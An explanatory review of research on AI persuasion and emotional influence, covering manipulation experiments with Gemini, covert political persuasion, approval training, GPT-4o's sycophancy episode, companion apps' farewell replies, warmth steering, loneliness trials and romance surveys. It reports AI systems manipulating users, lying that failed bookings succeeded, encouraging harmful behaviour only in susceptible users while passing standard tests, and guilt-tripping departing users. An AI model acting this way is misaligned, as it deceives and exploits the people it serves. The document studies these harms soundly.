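Akbulut and colleagues reported most results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. In the finance studies, 316 of the 644 people who talked to the Gemini that was told to manipulate strengthened the preference they already had, and 328 didn't, which gives odds of 0.96. Among those who read the cards, 99 of 588 strengthened their preference and 489 didn't, which gives odds of 0.20. Dividing 0.96 by 0.20 gives an odds ratio of about 4.8. A ratio of 1 would mean that talking to Gemini made no difference compared with reading the cards. The shares who strengthened their preference were 49% and 17%, so this was about 2.9 times as common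 in the Gemini group, not 4.8 times.

The following shares are calculated from counts in the paper's appendix. "Changed sides" means people who started on the other side and ended up favouring the option that the cards or Gemini argued for.

| Outcome | Read the cards | Gemini with a hidden goal | Gemini told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
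| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Talking to Gemini made a large difference in finance, a moderate one in policy and little or none in most of the health results. The differences in policy donations and in payments for supplements could all be due to chance. The cards were also one-sided, so the figures measure how much more a conversation achieved than one-sided reading. The effect might have been larger compared with no persuasion at all.

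In the policy studies, 30.3% of Gemini's replies contained at least one manipulative cue when it had instructions to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. But the share of people who changed sides was similar with the instructions (49%) and without them (46%), and the difference could be due to chance.

Replies that appealed to fear or guilt were even associated with slightly less change, while those that disparaged other groups or cast doubt on people's sources of information were associated with more. These are only correlations. Gemini may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting, in which case the resistance, rather than the appeal to fear, would explain the smaller change.

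Elsewhere, the instructions to manipulate made more difference. In the health studies, 55% of participants changed sides when Gemini had these instructions and 41% when it didn't. In finance, the instructions raised the share of participants who strengthened their existing preference from 42% to 49%. Manipulation can work, but a test of propensity, which counts a chatbot's attempts, is therefore a poor way to measure efficacy, or whether those attempts succeed.

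In one comparison, Gemini was less persuasive than the health cards. Among people who started out neutral or leaning towards the supplement it was promoting, 50% strengthened that preference after talking to the version with only a hidden goal, compared with 58% of those who read the cards (odds ratio 0.73). The health cards were unusually effective, perhaps because they were written as reviews by other users, such as "Out cold in 15 minutes!" Participants also found Gemini repetitive on health and rated its knowledge at only 2.8 out of 5, compared with 4.3 on policy. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its safety training made it a duller advocate. A chatbot without that training might have done better, so the result is better evidence about this Gemini than about people's resistance to medical sales talk.

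Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two. Indian participants were more willing to sign petitions and give up their bonuses over policy, but less likely to strengthen their views. However, this comparison combined all participants in each country, including those who read the cards, so some of the differences may reflect how readily people agree to things in a study, no matter who asks.

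### Whether influence requires insight into the individual

According to the argument about capable agents, an agent must predict how people will respond before it can steer them. These experiments suggest that a very crude prediction can be enough. If the same facts move most people, an agent that recovers deposits could send every landlady the date she received the money, photographs of the clean flat and the legal deadline for returning the deposit, without finding out whether she is kind or afraid of solicitors.

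This makes a chatbot's influence weaker evidence that it understands people. A chatbot that moves opinions by 12 points may have no special insight into the people it talks to. It may persuade them by quickly producing a lot of information about the topic, such as rail fares.

In contrast, Dalmiere and colleagues cite four studies with 1,788 people in which messages that ChatGPT had tailored to the reader were more persuasive than general ones, on subjects such as exercise and charity. They also cite an experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information, had 81% higher odds of persuading someone than a human without it. But that comparison changes both the persuader and the information, so it can't show how much the information contributed.

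Dalmiere and colleagues couldn't reproduce the benefit of personalisation. Although GPT-4 had each reader's age, politics and a personal value they had described, its texts were no more persuasive than neutral ones. Every GPT-4 text in the study was personalised, so it is unknown whether a general one would have been even less persuasive.

The small gain from personalisation in the 2025 experiments, 0.4 points on average, measures only the effect of giving the chatbot information before the conversation began. That information included the participant's opinion and reasons, and in some versions also details such as age and party. Even without it, the chatbot could read everything the participant typed and answer their objections, which may partly explain why conversations were more persuasive than written messages. For example, if a man says he opposes a new railway because of the cost, a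 chatbot needs only modest insight to talk about the cost.

Facts did little to explain who signed petitions. But the eight strategies in that experiment differed much less in their effect on signatures than on opinions, so there is no sign that getting people to act takes deep insight either. The most useful thing to know about someone was probably whether they already agreed, which a chatbot can find out by asking.

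Facts may also be unusually persuasive on political questions, because the relevant ones are public and the same for everyone. Whether a lonely man should join a climbing class depends mostly on facts about him, such as how he felt at the last party he went to. None of these experiments tested a choice like that, or a chatbot that the person had known for months and was fond of.

### What happens outside a paid survey

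Almost all the participants in these studies took part for the money and had agreed to discuss whatever the researchers chose. At home, they might have ended the conversation or changed the subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how much this matters. They built a chatbot that worked much like ChatGPT or Claude, and 3,160 registered voters in three American states used it for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, they secretly changed the chatbot for some of the voters. Whenever a conversation offered a natural opening, it argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everybody.

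Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, which is barely distinguishable from no effect. Some of the participants whose chatbot had stayed neutral then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, as in the earlier experiments. It moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. In a yes-or-no vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the eight weeks would have shifted the result by 1 percentage point and the single persuasive conversation by 21.

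The main obstacle was that the chatbot rarely raised basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Velez and colleagues also cite Anthropic figures showing that only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting during a week in September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections.

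Even people who saw the arguments changed their views little. Adjusting for those the chatbot never reached raises the estimated effect only to 0.068 standard deviations. A typical hidden attempt contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation, so the hidden attempts may have persuaded less partly because they contained fewer facts. Users in the hidden-persuasion group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did and were slightly less willing to keep using it, so a company that tried harder to persuade users might lose customers.

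A company might have a larger effect than this experiment found, because the researchers deliberately kept the instructions restrained and didn't train the model to persuade. But they also paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, which probably gave the model more chances to persuade them than normal use would. The experiment is still the best available evidence on everyday use, and it suggests that the large effects in paid surveys depend heavily on having people's attention.

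Most of the studies also measured opinions within minutes of the conversation. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to 2,782 people from their experiments with human experts, five to ten months after they had taken part. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations disappeared within about four and a half months.

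Some of the effect did last, though, which counts against the common suspicion that participants in such studies just tell researchers what they seem to want to hear. Someone who was only being polite would have little reason to give the same answer months later. It is unknown how long the effects would last if the conversations continued.

The stakes in these experiments were low. Signing a petition takes a minute, the bonus people gave up was only £1, and participants in the finance studies risked a small bonus rather than their savings. People may well be more careful with their own pensions. They might also be less careful, since victims of fraud often lose far more than a pound, but these experiments don't show which is more likely.

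The shortage of openings is largely a problem for political persuasion. A chatbot designed to bring up basic income may go weeks without a suitable moment, while a companion app designed to keep a man from logging off has an opening every time he says good night.

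## How training and product design produce emotional influence

When a companion app answers a user's "good night" by begging them to stay, someone at the company may have told it to. But the begging can also arise unplanned if the company trains its model on users' reactions and some users respond well to begging.

### How approval shapes a model

In post-training, a model learns to give replies that score highly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of the criteria for ChatGPT's scores, including whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The company can learn what users like from their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings cost it nothing, and a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

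Suppose many users tell a chatbot that they are thinking of skipping an evening class. It tells some that they would probably enjoy the class once they got there, and others that they have earned a night in. If the second reply gets more thumbs-up, a model trained on those ratings will learn to give similar replies. When a lonely user stays home on the chatbot's advice, the rating he gives that evening can't reflect the friends he might have made in the class.

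Real users' ratings seem to have this weakness. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a chatbot partly on "Love" reactions from its users. These reactions correlated with continued use of the product, so a company has a commercial reason to want more of them. But the researchers warn that training on these reactions alone would mainly reward a positive tone.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked at users' ratings of conversations with Claude. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, values or actions were rated positively more often than average. Where the distortion seemed to have already happened, ratings were well below average if it had affected people's value judgements or actions, but above average if it had affected their beliefs about reality. People may notice when they have done something they regret, but someone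 with a false belief has no reason to complain about it. The study can't show how the same users would have rated a better reply.

### Learning which users to mislead

Training on approval could also teach a model to treat different users differently. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. The researchers trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

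When simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, a model learned it within a few rounds of training. In one setting, a user told a therapy chatbot that he was tempted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and the chatbot encouraged drug use. In another, a ticket booking failed, and the chatbot told the user, who couldn't see the error, that it had gone through.

Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible, meaning that they approved when the chatbot encouraged them to do harmful things. The background notes on the susceptible users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior in these users and still gave everyone else sensible advice. This also happened when the notes didn't mention gullibility, as long as something distinguished the two groups.

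Some invented numbers show why. Suppose 70% of ordinary users approve of sensible advice and 10% approve of encouragement, while for susceptible users the figures are 30% and 90%. With 98 ordinary users and two susceptible ones, the expected number of thumbs-up is as follows:

| What the model does | From ordinary users | From susceptible users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises everyone sensibly | 68.6 | 0.6 | 69.2 |
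| Encourages everyone | 9.8 | 1.8 | 11.6 |
| Encourages only the susceptible | 68.6 | 1.8 | 70.4 |

Training will favour targeting the susceptible users if the model can tell the two groups apart, because this earns the most approval. The agent that sold climbing weekends also did best by misleading only its trusting customers, but it had to calculate the odds. Here the model needs no plan, because training reinforces whatever behaviour earns approval. The company would see its approval rate rise by about one point and might reasonably take this as an improvement.

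Williams and colleagues found the harmful behaviour hard to remove. When they added ordinary safety training, making it up to three-quarters of the data, the model behaved almost as badly but did better on standard safety tests. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped more, though it could also backfire. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead tried to talk users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (flattering people or agreeing with them too readily) couldn't distinguish the model that targeted 2% of users from the original.

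These results are two years old, and the model was small even then, although larger models with up to 27 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths) behaved similarly. The bigger limitation is that the researchers decided what the simulated users would approve of. They argue that the problem would arise even if only a few real users reacted this way, which is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show how many do. Testing this on real people would mean deliberately training a chatbot to harm them. Nobody appears to have done so, and the closest thing to a replication happened by accident.

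### The over-agreeable GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company had noticed a problem and changed the model's instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

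The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. The blogger Willison quotes the company's first explanation in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

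OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version had liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. Their approval was unlikely to reveal the problem, because the fault was that the model pleased people too much.

OpenAI didn't report an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up signal, so its account can't show how much the ratings contributed. The account also doesn't suggest that GPT-4o singled out susceptible users. The model flattered people widely enough for the fault to become obvious within days, and one that flattered only one user in 50 would probably have stayed in use longer.

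### What companion apps say when people try to leave

Product design can have a similar effect to training. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first measured how often people say goodbye to a chatbot instead of closing the window. Users said goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations, depending on the chatbot, but in more than half of the longest ones. An app that responds to goodbyes will therefore mostly reach its most engaged users.

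The researchers then sent 200 farewells to each of six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the users, chatting for four exchanges before saying it was leaving. The study's figure of 37% for manipulative replies is an average across five of the apps, which ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish that belongs to a public benefit corporation, gave no manipulative replies.

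In about a third of the manipulative replies, the chatbot suggested that the user was leaving too soon. It seems harsh to call this manipulative, since many hosts say "You're leaving already?" to their guests. Without these replies, the overall figure would fall to about a quarter. The audit also doesn't show who was responsible for the manipulative replies. Apps that earn money from advertising and subscriptions have an obvious reason to keep people talking, but users create the characters on Character.AI, and some may have wanted a clingy one.

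To test whether a companion's reply to a farewell affects how long people stay, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 Americans chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies, including a plain goodbye, and people could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges, with the plain goodbye worded slightly differently, and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

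| Jessie's reply | Seconds people stayed | Messages they sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says a plain goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving so soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

The paper's headline claim that manipulation increased engagement by up to 14 times matches the increase in messages. But the time people stayed rose at most about sixfold, or by 82 seconds.

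People stayed because the promise of one more thing made them curious, or because several of the other replies made them angry enough to answer back, not because they were enjoying themselves. In a sample of conversations that continued, three-quarters of people repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite about it, as they might be with a person.

Some of the extra time may come from simply having a message to answer, since a plain goodbye gives people nothing to respond to. The researchers didn't test an ordinary friendly question, such as one about someone's weekend plans. Guilt made no measurable difference, which is unsurprising after 15 minutes with an unfamiliar companion, but it might matter more to someone who has talked to the same one every night for a year.

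The last column helps explain how such replies could spread. Replies that pleaded with customers or described grabbing their arms put them off, but promising one more thing kept them longest without making them more eager to quit. A company that kept whatever lengthened conversations and dropped whatever annoyed people would end up using that promise.

### An experiment that adjusted a model's warmth

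The best evidence on longer relationships comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), which reports an experiment at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers studied relationship-seeking behaviour, in which a model invites closeness with the user, for example by joking, expressing emotions, claiming to have had experiences, confiding in the user or showing an interest in their life.

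The researchers wanted to vary this behaviour by degrees, as a drug trial varies the dose. They took Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, and changed its activations at one of its layers:

new activations = original activations + λ × *v*

Here *v* is a steering vector, a list of numbers that the researchers found by training on thousands of paired replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding. The multiplier λ sets the vector's strength: at 0 the model behaves as usual, at +1 it is at its warmest, and at −1 it is cold and formal. Steering is more complicated than a written instruction to be warm, but it is harder for users to override. In tests, the steered model's behaviour hardly changed when a user asked for a different style, while models with written instructions changed a lot.

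In spring 2025, 2,028 UK adults entered the main trial and talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), to either emotional topics or debates about UK policy, and to a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. Because assignment was random, differences between groups come from the model or the topic, not from lonely people choosing the warmer versions.

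The following figures compare the two relationship-seeking doses with the two relationship-avoiding ones, on scales from 0 to 100:

| What participants reported | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| The AI was engaging | +7.4 |
| The AI was likeable | +5.4 |
| The AI was helpful | +0.2 (could be chance) |
| They felt understood and connected | +10.3 |
| They were sad when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
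| They relied on the AI | +2.7 |
| They were comfortable sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| They saw the AI as more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| They expected to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

Liking and attachment both peaked at a warmth dose of about 0.5, and people liked the warmest model less. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the uncanny valley, the unease people can feel at a robot that looks almost human.

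In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the others. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to four points, partly because people had warmed to the colder versions. Meanwhile, sadness at the end of the week's conversations grew, and it grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "liking" and "wanting" diverging, as in addiction, where people keep craving something they enjoy less and less.

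The evidence doesn't fully support the comparison with addiction. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the AI for good. Some may have been sad to lose a pleasant paid job, though that wouldn't explain why the warmer versions of the AI made people sadder.

The researchers also measured attachment through behavior. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took time and earned nothing extra, but 44% did it. The moderately warm version got the most goodbyes, but the coldest also got quite a few, so there was no clear overall difference between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions. This only partly supports the questionnaire results.

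Kirk and colleagues also found that about 23% of participants became sadder at parting from the AI while liking it less, a pattern they call a signal of dependency. That figure includes people whose feelings changed only a little, so it doesn't mean that nearly a quarter were dependent. Comparing the groups is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed the pattern. When the relationship-seeking version also discussed emotional topics, as companions usually do, there was one more for every 11 people.

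None of this made people noticeably happier or unhappier over the month. People felt slightly better right after talking to a relationship-seeking version (2.5 points), but the benefit faded over the weeks. The researchers found no effect on emotional health, which combined measures such as depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, or on social health, which covered loneliness and contact with other people. The estimates were precise enough to rule out all but small average effects, though a few vulnerable people could still have been seriously affected.

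People who discussed their feelings ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than those who debated policy. But those who discussed their feelings did no worse than a separate group who had talked to the AI only once. The researchers didn't assign people to that group at random, but the comparison suggests that discussing feelings did no harm and that debating policy helped somewhat.

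Increasing the model's warmth also made it more sycophantic, so it's unclear how much of the attachment came from its friendliness and how much from its agreeing with people. The experiment also doesn't yet show whether attachment lets an AI influence people in other ways. Each week the AI discussed moral dilemmas with participants and talked to them about giving part of a £5 bonus to charity, but the researchers are reporting those results separately.

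### Whether models have become warmer

Kirk and colleagues also gave the same 100 prompts to 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, and had GPT-4.1 score the replies for relationship-seeking on a scale of 1 to 10. The average score rose by 0.95 points a year. The median model of 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as the experimental model at a dose of 0.28, which is more than halfway from its normal setting to the dose people liked best.

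Training on approval would explain this, since people approve of warm replies most early in a conversation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that training on human feedback may reward models for manipulating users. But the figures show only that models became warmer, not why. Developers may have chosen a friendlier style because customers asked for one. The scores are also based on a single reply to each prompt, so they don't show how the models behave after a month of use.

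### Memory and familiarity

In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, giving the AI memory made people see it as slightly more of a friend but did not affect how much they liked it. Among people whose model had no memory, those with a warm model were more likely to think it remembered them.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that repeated contact did more than personalisation to make people feel close to an AI. In the study, 992 people asked an AI for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Some used a model with notes on their earlier conversations, some used one with a profile from a long questionnaire, and some used one with no information about them. The result supports the finding from persuasion experiments that influence doesn't require much insight into the individual, though five days is a short time to build up shared memories.

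### Whether chatbots make people lonely

Heavy chatbot users tend to be lonelier, but loneliness may be why they use chatbots. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run with OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation.

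People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, saw less of other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. But they chose how long to talk. The researchers accounted for how lonely people were at the start, which helps, but it can't separate the chatbot's effect from the effects of other events during the month. For example, if a man's only friend in the city moves away in the second week, he will probably become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more.

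The randomised comparisons are better evidence, and the effects were small. People assigned to have personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier, but also slightly less dependent on the chatbot, than people who could talk about anything. People who used voice were a little less lonely than those who used text, after adjusting for time spent. Loneliness fell on average over the four weeks, but every group used ChatGPT, so the change of season could explain the drop. How lonely people were at the start was by far the best predictor of how lonely they were at the end.

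A more recent trial took AI away instead. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and enforced this by blocking more than 30 assistants. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Their mood and general wellbeing didn't clearly change. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, although about three in ten participants didn't answer that survey.

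An effect of 0.10 is small. It would move someone from the 50th percentile of loneliness to the 46th. Participants also knew whether they had given up AI, and may have expected to feel more sociable. But the trial does show that AI can affect loneliness in people who aren't seeking a relationship with it, since most participants used ChatGPT mainly for work and practical tasks. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to an AI, and those questions may have led to longer conversations.

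The evidence on companion apps over longer periods is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and followed up with them about a year later. Sustained AI companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because those users had less contact with other people. The researchers didn't control who kept using the app, and only 37% of participants answered the second survey, so people whose lives were already getting worse may account for some of the link.

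### Coming to prefer the chatbot

Chatbots may change whom people turn to for emotional support, even if they have little effect on loneliness. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. Only those who had preferred the AI rated its support as better than a person's. But talking to the AI for five minutes made people more willing to choose it next time, whichever they had preferred at first.

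Shi and colleagues also reanalysed data from the OpenAI trial. Over the four weeks, people's preferences shifted towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations became personal. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) found that people who talked to a sycophantic AI for three weeks became nearly as likely to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. They also became less satisfied with their real social lives. When offered a choice of styles, most people chose the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood, not because its advice was better. If companies train on such choices, they will get more models with that style.

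### Evidence that chatbots help

Some chatbots do make people feel better. De Freitas, who led the study of farewells, also worked on *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), in which people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. They felt less lonely after each session. But 23% of them dropped out, compared with 14% of the control group, and those who got nothing from the conversations may have been the most likely to leave.

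Not everyone who tries a companion gets hooked. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a trial in which people either talked to a companion or played word games every day for 21 days. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. The trial had only 183 participants, and they hadn't sought out a companion, so it is weaker evidence about people like Vera, who fell in love with Claude.

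The most encouraging trial tested Flourish, the wellbeing app from the study of farewells. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), people with access to the app were in a better mood after six weeks than the control group (*d* = 0.33), so the average person with access felt better than about 63% of those without it. Loneliness fell in both groups over the semester, but faster among those with the app. Flourish achieved this without making it hard to leave. In the farewell study, it never tried to keep simulated users in the conversation after they said goodbye.

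## How many people use AI for romance, according to surveys

Researchers recruited nearly everyone in those trials, so the results can't show how many people start a romance with a chatbot on their own. Surveys are the main evidence on that, and their estimates vary widely. American figures include 8% of teenagers, 10% of young adults, 15% of young adults who already have a partner, and 28% of all adults. One of the better polls implies that the share of adults is only about 2%.

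### From advice about love to an AI girlfriend

Suppose the man with the curry meets a woman at the climbing class. He could involve a chatbot in several ways, each more romantic than the one before:

1. He asks it for advice about love, such as whether it is too soon to text her.
2. He gets help with dating, by having it write the text or improve his dating profile.
3. He turns to it for emotional support when she doesn't reply.
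4. He flirts with it once, late in the evening, to see what it will say.
5. He makes it his girlfriend and talks to her every night, much as Vera does with Theodore.

Only flirting with the chatbot and having it as a girlfriend are romantic use. Survey questions often don't separate these from other uses, especially if they contain the word "relationship", since a man who tells a chatbot about his day might say he has a relationship with it. Axios' *Gen Z fears (and loves) AI* (2026) reports a survey by the marketing agency VML in which 49% of Gen Z respondents (born from about 1997 onwards) said they had a meaningful relationship with AI. In the same survey, 37% could imagine falling in love with an AI companion, but most people who can imagine doing something like this never do it.

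Survey results also depend on the period they cover. The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that about a third of people in a British survey had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social contact in the past year. Only 8% did so every week, and 4% every day. None of these figures measures romantic use specifically.

### The Elon University poll

*The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) reports a poll that YouGov carried out for Elon University in May 2026. YouGov interviewed 4,268 American adults who use the internet and kept 4,031 to match the population on age, sex, race and education. Of these, 1,000 counted as "AI companion users" and answered many further questions. After weighting, companion users made up 27% of the sample.

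Among the companion users, 9% said they had used AI for romantic chat in the past six months. The share of all adult internet users is therefore

0.27 × 0.09 = 0.024

or about 2.4%, which is roughly one person in 41. The poll's margin of error is 3.68 percentage points, but that applies to answers near 50%. For an answer near 9% the margin is about two points, so chance alone could put the share of internet users anywhere between 1.9% and 3%.

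The 27% is a much less useful figure. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), the illustrated report on the poll, lists the uses that made someone a companion user. One was enough:

- amusing or entertaining themselves
- sharing thoughts and experiences
- asking for advice on personal matters
- seeking companionship when lonely
- discussing their feelings or what was on their mind
- role-playing situations they might face
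- romantic chat.

Entertainment was by far the most common, at 66%. This category would include someone who only asked ChatGPT for a limerick. One person in this group, though counted as a companion user, wrote of AI that "the idea of it being anything personal is abhorrent to me". According to the report, some people in the group may just be "fooling around".

If entertainment were not counted, at least 38% of companion users would still qualify, because that share used AI for personal advice, the next most common of the seven uses. They make up about 10% of internet users. The share of internet users who qualify would therefore be between about 10% and 27%, depending on how many people used AI only to amuse themselves.

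Romantic chat was more common among men (11% of companion users) than women (6%), and among people aged 18 to 44 (10%) than older people (6%). It also rose with use of AI in general, from 2% of companion users who chatted a few times a year to 13% of those who chatted every day.

In answer to a separate question, 9% of companion users said they had used AI for sexual chat or role-play. The share of internet users who had used AI for romantic or sexual chat or role-play is presumably between 2.4%, if everyone who reported sexual use also reported romantic chat, and 4.9%, if none of them did.

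### Companionship

Many more surveys cover companionship than romance. The companionship surveys can help check the results of the romance surveys, but they can't show how many people have an AI girlfriend.

The best survey comes from the Pew Research Center, which recruits its panel by post from randomly chosen addresses. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026*. About half never used chatbots. According to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), 10% used them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship.

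At first sight this contradicts the Elon poll, with its 27% of companion users. But multiplying Elon's figures for separate uses by 0.27 gives shares that are close to Pew's:

| Use | Elon poll, share of internet users | Pew, share of all adults |
|---|---|---|
| Companionship (Elon: when lonely) | 5% | 4% |
| Personal advice (Pew: emotional support or advice) | 10% | 10% |
| Fun or entertainment | 18% | 25% |

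The surveys worded their questions differently, so some of the agreement may be luck. The agreement is still encouraging, because YouGov's panel members sign up for surveys themselves, while Pew's are a random sample. If Elon's respondents had greatly exaggerated their personal use of AI, the shares for companionship and advice should have been well above Pew's.

Companionship is rarer among older people. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) gives the following shares by age:

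| Age | Emotional support or advice | Companionship |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 20% | 7% |
| 30–49 | 13% | 6% |
| 50–64 | 4% | 2% |
| 65 and over | 2% | 1% |

Even random samples can produce very different results. AP-NORC's *Young adults are leading the way in AI adoption* (2025) found that 16% of American adults had used AI for companionship, four times Pew's figure. This is probably partly because AP-NORC asked whether people had ever used AI this way, which includes people who tried it only once. It also asked about AI in general, whereas Pew asked about chatbots.

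The highest of these figures is for young people. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, November 2026) reports a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, a third of whom had used AI as a companion. In most of the countries, those who had done so most often gave the companionship a medium rating. The British, Americans and Canadians were the least interested in AI overall, so the figure may be too high for those countries.

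### Young adults

Gallup also ran the most widely quoted survey of AI romance among young adults, for the Walton Family Foundation and the *Harvard Business Review*. EMARKETER's *Gen Z Adults Tend to Use AI for Productivity* (2026) describes the sample of 2,473 Americans aged 18 to 28 as nationally representative. Fortune (2026) reports that the survey finished in October 2025 and that a researcher at the Wharton business school led it. In the month before they were surveyed, 10% had used a chatbot as a girlfriend or boyfriend. EMARKETER's *Study shows Gen Z relies on AI for work* reports that 23% had used AI as a friend.

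The 10% covers anyone who had done this in the past month, though people sometimes describe this group as monthly users. It would include someone who tried it only once, that October.

Gallup's figure of 10% is hard to reconcile with the Elon poll. In the Elon poll, about 37% of internet users aged 18 to 49 were companion users, and 10% of companion users under 45 reported romantic chat, so the share of younger internet users was a little under 4%. The Elon poll also covered six months, a longer period than Gallup's, which should have made its figure higher. Age could explain some of the gap, since Gallup surveyed nobody over 28. But people aged 18 to 28 make up about two-fifths of those aged 18 to 44, so the two surveys would agree only if almost nobody aged 29 to 44 had used a chatbot for romantic chat.

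It also exceeds the 7% of people under 30 who told Pew they used chatbots for companionship. The 7% isn't a strict upper limit on romantic use, because someone who flirts with a chatbot casually might tell Pew that he uses it for fun. But anyone who considers a chatbot his girlfriend would surely say he uses it for companionship.

*Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2026) reported a still higher figure from a survey for the Institute for Family Studies and Brigham Young University's Wheatley Institute. Among 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married, 15% often chatted with a romantic AI companion that acted like a committed partner. The share was about 17% among married people and 13% among those who were dating.

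Respondents chose from a four-point scale from "never" to "often". The researchers call those who chose "often" regular users and believe, based on other surveys rather than this one, that "often" means at least once a month. Someone who thinks most people never use AI for romance might call twice a year "often".

Another 34% of the sample said they had experimented with such a companion. Together with the regular users, that would mean about half of young Americans with a partner had tried an AI romance. This is very hard to believe, because only 33% of adults under 30 in Pew's random sample said they used chatbots for fun or entertainment. Fortune cites Pew data showing that 66% of people that age had ever used a chatbot. If the rate is similar among people with partners, about three in four of those who had used a chatbot would have tried a romance with one.

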